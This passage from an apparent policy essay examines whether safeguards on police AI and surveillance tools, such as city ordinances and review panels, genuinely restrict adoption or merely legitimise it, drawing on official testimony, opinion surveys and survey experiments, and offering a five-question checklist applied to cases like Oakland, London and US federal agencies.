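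*Citizen Perspectives on Necessary Safeguards to the Use of AI* (2023) reports interviews with people in several countries. Apart from some worries about facial recognition, they were more concerned with how the police use AI than with whether they use it at all. They wanted the police to justify each use and keep to declared purposes. But there were too few interviews in each country to compare subgroups, so the study can't show whether the people most exposed to policing agree.

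Khan and White would object that majority support is irrelevant. They note that a large majority of white Americans approved of racial segregation, and that this did not make it just. This is a strong argument for rights that no council can vote away, but it is less persuasive against a vote on whether the police may keep parking data for 30 days or 90.

The underlying disagreement is about whether any version of a tool is acceptable. People who reject every version will see a narrower, better-run programme as harder to abolish, while people who accept some uses will see it as progress. Evidence about adoption can't settle that disagreement, but it can show whether the limits restricted what the public body did.

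### What Oakland's officials said

The clearest testimony about conditions legitimising adoption comes from officials who were praising the conditions. *Surveillance Ordinance Facts in California* quotes Michael Ford, who manages parking and mobility programmes for Oakland's transport department. He wrote that the ordinance "clearly helped our proposals sail through the City Council with unanimous votes" once the privacy commission had endorsed them. Joe DeVries, the city's chief privacy officer, said the council had "easily and unanimously approved each recommendation put forth by the commission".

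DeVries contrasted this with 2013, when Oakland had no privacy policies and its plan for a city-wide surveillance centre met a public outcry. So the city found it much easier to get projects approved once it had a vetting process. But the later proposals were mostly smaller, and the country was no longer preoccupied with Edward Snowden's leaks about government spying.

Their statements are also compatible with the conditions having imposed real limits. Ford added that the process made his staff deal with issues they might have overlooked. DeVries was describing votes on the commission's recommendations, which could include changes that staff had not wanted. Ford was talking about parking technology, so his experience may not apply to police tools. The campaigners who compiled the fact sheet chose quotations to persuade Portland to pass a similar law, so they had little reason to include an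 official whose proposal had failed.

The police chief of Davis, another California city with an ordinance, said that the council had "approved most of what we've asked for" and that the real goal had been disclosure. A department that sees the law that way will prepare its reports carefully but may not expect a refusal.

### Do stated safeguards raise support?

If safeguards calm opposition, hearing about them should make people more willing to accept a tool. Most opinion polls can't show whether this happens because they ask everyone the same question. The Home Office surveyed 3,920 people in England and Wales for *Public attitudes to police use of facial recognition technology* (2025) and found that 64% supported police use and 11% opposed it. Support ranged from 81% among people who trusted the police completely to 30% among those who did not trust them at all.

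The published questions varied the crime, the place and the purpose, but not the safeguards. The answers depended heavily on these details. For example, 79% thought live facial recognition was always or usually acceptable in high-crime areas, compared with 36% for low-crime areas. A government paper, *Law enforcement use of biometrics facial recognition*, nevertheless mentioned the survey straight after saying there was public support for police use "with the necessary safeguards". The claim may be true, but the published results don't test it.

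Another British survey included the safeguards in its question. Sampson reports in *UK citizens say the police should be using AI* that 61.3% of 10,114 people supported police AI if it came with strong accountability, oversight and other safeguards. Fewer than 20% thought there was already enough accountability. The survey didn't ask a second group the same question without the safeguards, so it can't show how many people supported police AI because of them. Sampson works at the research centre that ran the survey and is also a director of Facewatch, a facial recognition company.

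Experiments can isolate a safeguard's effect by giving randomly chosen groups different information. In *Public Support for State Surveillance*, Ziller and Helbling (2021) told people in Germany, France, Spain and the United Kingdom about a planned surveillance law that included facial recognition. In *Governmental AI projects and perceived trustworthiness*, Kleizen, van Dooren and Verhoest told Belgians about government AI for finding road damage, detecting tax fraud and tracking crowds, then added various promises. In *Institutional factors driving citizen perceptions of AI in government*, Schiff, Schiff and colleagues asked 4,198 Americans about a sheriff's office or the FBI using AI to predict crime or detect police misconduct.

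| Experiment | What some participants read | Effect on support |
|---|---|---|
| Ziller and Helbling | The law would affect only potential criminals | Up by 0.21 to 0.36 standard deviations, depending on the country |
| Ziller and Helbling | Experts had found that the data would not be secure | Down by 0.19 to 0.37 standard deviations |
| Ziller and Helbling | The number of recent terrorist attacks and deaths | Up by 0.26 to 0.48 standard deviations |
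| Kleizen and colleagues | Lawyers would supervise the project, staff would check the AI's output, or officials would look for discrimination | Little or none |
| Schiff and colleagues | The agency lacked the resources and expertise to use the tool fully | No measurable change |

A standard deviation measures how widely people's answers vary. A rise of 0.3 standard deviations would move someone in the middle past about 12% of the other participants.

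A specific limit on whom the law would affect raised support noticeably. The law was hypothetical, so nobody had enforced the limit, which means stated safeguards can raise support without enforcement. Other research suggests that people respond to concrete limits. *Understanding public acceptance of data collection by intelligence services in the Netherlands* (Oomens, van Wegberg and colleagues, 2025) found that the type of threat, whose data the services collected and how long they kept it all affected acceptance among 1,423 Dutch people. In a Police Scotland survey, 49% were comfortable with live facial recognition in general, but about 60% were comfortable with three particular uses (Biometric Update's *Scottish public split over use of live facial recognition by Police Scotland*). The survey was open to anyone, so its figures may not represent Scotland.

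General promises had much less effect. The Belgian participants had just read that experts had doubts about privacy, and assurances about lawyers and human checks hardly changed their views. Their existing trust in government, opinion of AI and concern about privacy predicted their answers far better. The researchers had based their promises partly on the EU guidelines that Metzinger criticised.

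Bad news may affect public support more than good news does. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) surveyed public opinion on AI that might have experiences such as pain, a very different subject from policing. On a scale from −2 to 2, support averaged −0.70 among people told there were no safeguards against such suffering and 0.25 among those told there were some. The published answers imply an average of about 0.04 among people told nothing about safeguards. The bad news lowered support by about 0.7, while the good news raised it by only about 0.2, an increase that could be chance. *Authoritarian Surveillance and Public Support for Digital Governance Solutions* (Karpa and Rochlitz, 2024) found in experiments in Russia, Turkey, Estonia, Germany and the United States that learning about possible government misuse reduced support for digital tools. In the American policing study, by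 contrast, people did not seem to mind that an agency lacked expertise.

One explanation is that people already assume there are rules. King's College London's *Police use of facial recognition technology in the UK* found that many people did not know how little regulation there was. People who thought a safeguard already existed won't be reassured when it is announced, but they could be very alarmed to learn that it doesn't exist.

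None of these experiments compared safeguards that officials enforced with safeguards that they ignored. A researcher could do so with four groups. All would read about the same police tool, and three would also read about a limit on its use. Of those three, one would learn that the police had kept to the limit and another that they had broken it. If people who read only about the limit were as supportive as those who read that the police had kept to it, a police force could gain as much support by promising a limit as by keeping to it. Detecting a difference of 0.1 standard deviations would take roughly 1,600 people per group.

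Polls of the public may also miss legitimation, because a few councillors who feel able to vote yes can matter more than a small change in national opinion. Ford described the effect of safeguards on a city council, and Edelman their effect on judges. Safeguards also had little room to raise public support for police use of facial recognition in criminal investigations, which was 90% in 2020 and 89% in 2026, according to the University of Reading. Trust in the police to use it responsibly fell from 63% to about 55% over the same period.

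### Five questions to ask

The following questions help to tell real limits from reassuring ones, using evidence that is mostly available from public records.

1. **Could the conditions produce a refusal?** Someone must be able to name a result that would keep the tool out, and somebody other than its users must be able to act on it.
2. **Were they met on the day use began?** The evidence should have existed by then. A test that the tool passes three years later does not count.
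3. **Were they loosened once they mattered?** It is worth checking who asked for the change and whether new evidence supported it.
4. **Did use stay within its first purpose?** Logs are the best source, because a policy can stay the same while practice changes.
5. **Would the tool have been adopted anyway?** This means adopted without the conditions, and the answer is usually an estimate.

| Case | Could they produce a refusal? | Met on the first day? | Loosened? | Within first purpose? | Adopted anyway? |
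|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mitochondrial donation, Britain | Yes, the regulator could withhold a licence | Mostly; one risk remained | One test dropped after new evidence | Yes | Unclear; Parliament might not have legalised it |
| AI for breast screening, Britain | Yes, and they did in 2021 | Not in routine use | No | Not in routine use | Perhaps, as in parts of Sweden |
| Armed Heron drones, Germany | No, any completed assessment would do | Yes, before the 2022 vote | None reported | No change reported | Probably, and sooner |
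| New surveillance tools, Oakland | Yes, by a council vote | Yes, if the police asked for a vote | No, the city added a ban in 2021 | Disputed in court | Probably, along with some that failed |
| Police surveillance tools, San Francisco | Yes, but old tools could stay | Not for 22 older tools | Yes, by Proposition E | Reports too thin to tell | Mostly; many were already in use |
| Face matching, Detroit | Hardly, the police already had it | No, the rules came two years later | None reported | The rules narrowed it | Yes, it already had been |
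| Live facial recognition, London | No, the panel could only advise | Not all of them | They never bound the police | No | Almost certainly |
| Live facial recognition, Scotland | Only if the board can stop the chief constable | Not in use | No, but ministers have not promised a law | Not in use | Unclear |
| High-impact AI, US agencies | Yes, but agencies judge their own results | Often not shown | Yes, with a later deadline and a narrower test | Inventories rarely show it | Mostly; many tools were already in use |

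The answers don't add up to a score, because if nobody could have refused the tool, good answers to the next three questions show only that the police kept their promises. The first question is also about whether the conditions themselves could have led to a refusal, since a tool can be refused for other reasons. Germany's Social Democrats, for example, blocked the armed Heron drone in 2020 although it had not failed any condition.

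Loosening a condition isn't always a bad sign. The panel on mitochondrial donation dropped its request for monkey experiments because of new evidence, whereas Proposition E removed a step at which San Francisco could have refused a tool.

### Why the last question is the hardest

Every answer about whether a tool would have been adopted anyway combines something that happened with something that did not.

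| | The body adopts the tool under the conditions | The body does not adopt it under the conditions |
|---|---|---|
| It would have adopted the tool without them | The conditions did not change the decision, though they may have narrowed the use | The conditions constrained adoption |
| It would not have adopted the tool without them | The conditions legitimised adoption | Something else kept the tool out |

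Observers can see what a public body decided after setting conditions, but not what it would have decided without them. Officials who took part may not know either. A councillor who voted yes after reading a privacy report may sincerely believe the report was decisive, even if she would have voted yes without it.

Comparing adoption in cities with and without ordinances can give an estimate of the ordinances' effect. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20% of cities use a particular plate reader, and some cities then pass an ordinance. Three years later, 35% of those cities use the reader, compared with 50% of similar cities without an ordinance. That suggests the ordinances reduced adoption by 15 percentage points. If 60% of the cities with ordinances used the reader, that would suggest the ordinances had increased adoption by 10 points, as critics of oversight would predict.

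The two effects can also cancel out. If, among ten cities, an ordinance keeps the reader out of one and leads another to adopt it that would otherwise have refused, total adoption stays the same. Researchers would therefore need to look at different kinds of tools separately. Constraint should appear mainly among tools that do badly on the conditions, and legitimation mainly among tools that meet them but face strong public opposition.

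Researchers often allow for other differences between cities by comparing places where a measure narrowly passed with places where it narrowly failed. That would not work for California's early surveillance ordinances because the votes were not close. According to *Surveillance Ordinance Facts in California*, the first six passed unanimously and San Francisco's passed by 10 votes to 1.

The US Department of Veterans Affairs withdrew about 4% of its deployed high-impact AI tools around the federal deadline of April 2026. If it also withdrew about 4% of its other AI tools in the same months, the deadline probably made little difference. If it withdrew almost none of them, the case that the deadline constrained adoption would be much stronger.

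A government could get better evidence by introducing new conditions in randomly chosen places first. The Home Office could, for example, apply a new approval rule to half of the 43 police forces in England and Wales a year before the rest. With so few forces, the comparison would reliably detect only a difference in adoption of about 40 percentage points or more.

An easier method is to record predictions before anyone knows the outcome. Before writing conditions, a board could ask officials, vendors and outside observers to estimate separately how likely the body would be to adopt the tool if it set no conditions. These would still be guesses, but nobody could adjust them later to fit the result. The Scottish Police Authority could do this now, since it does not expect to decide on live facial recognition before August 2027.
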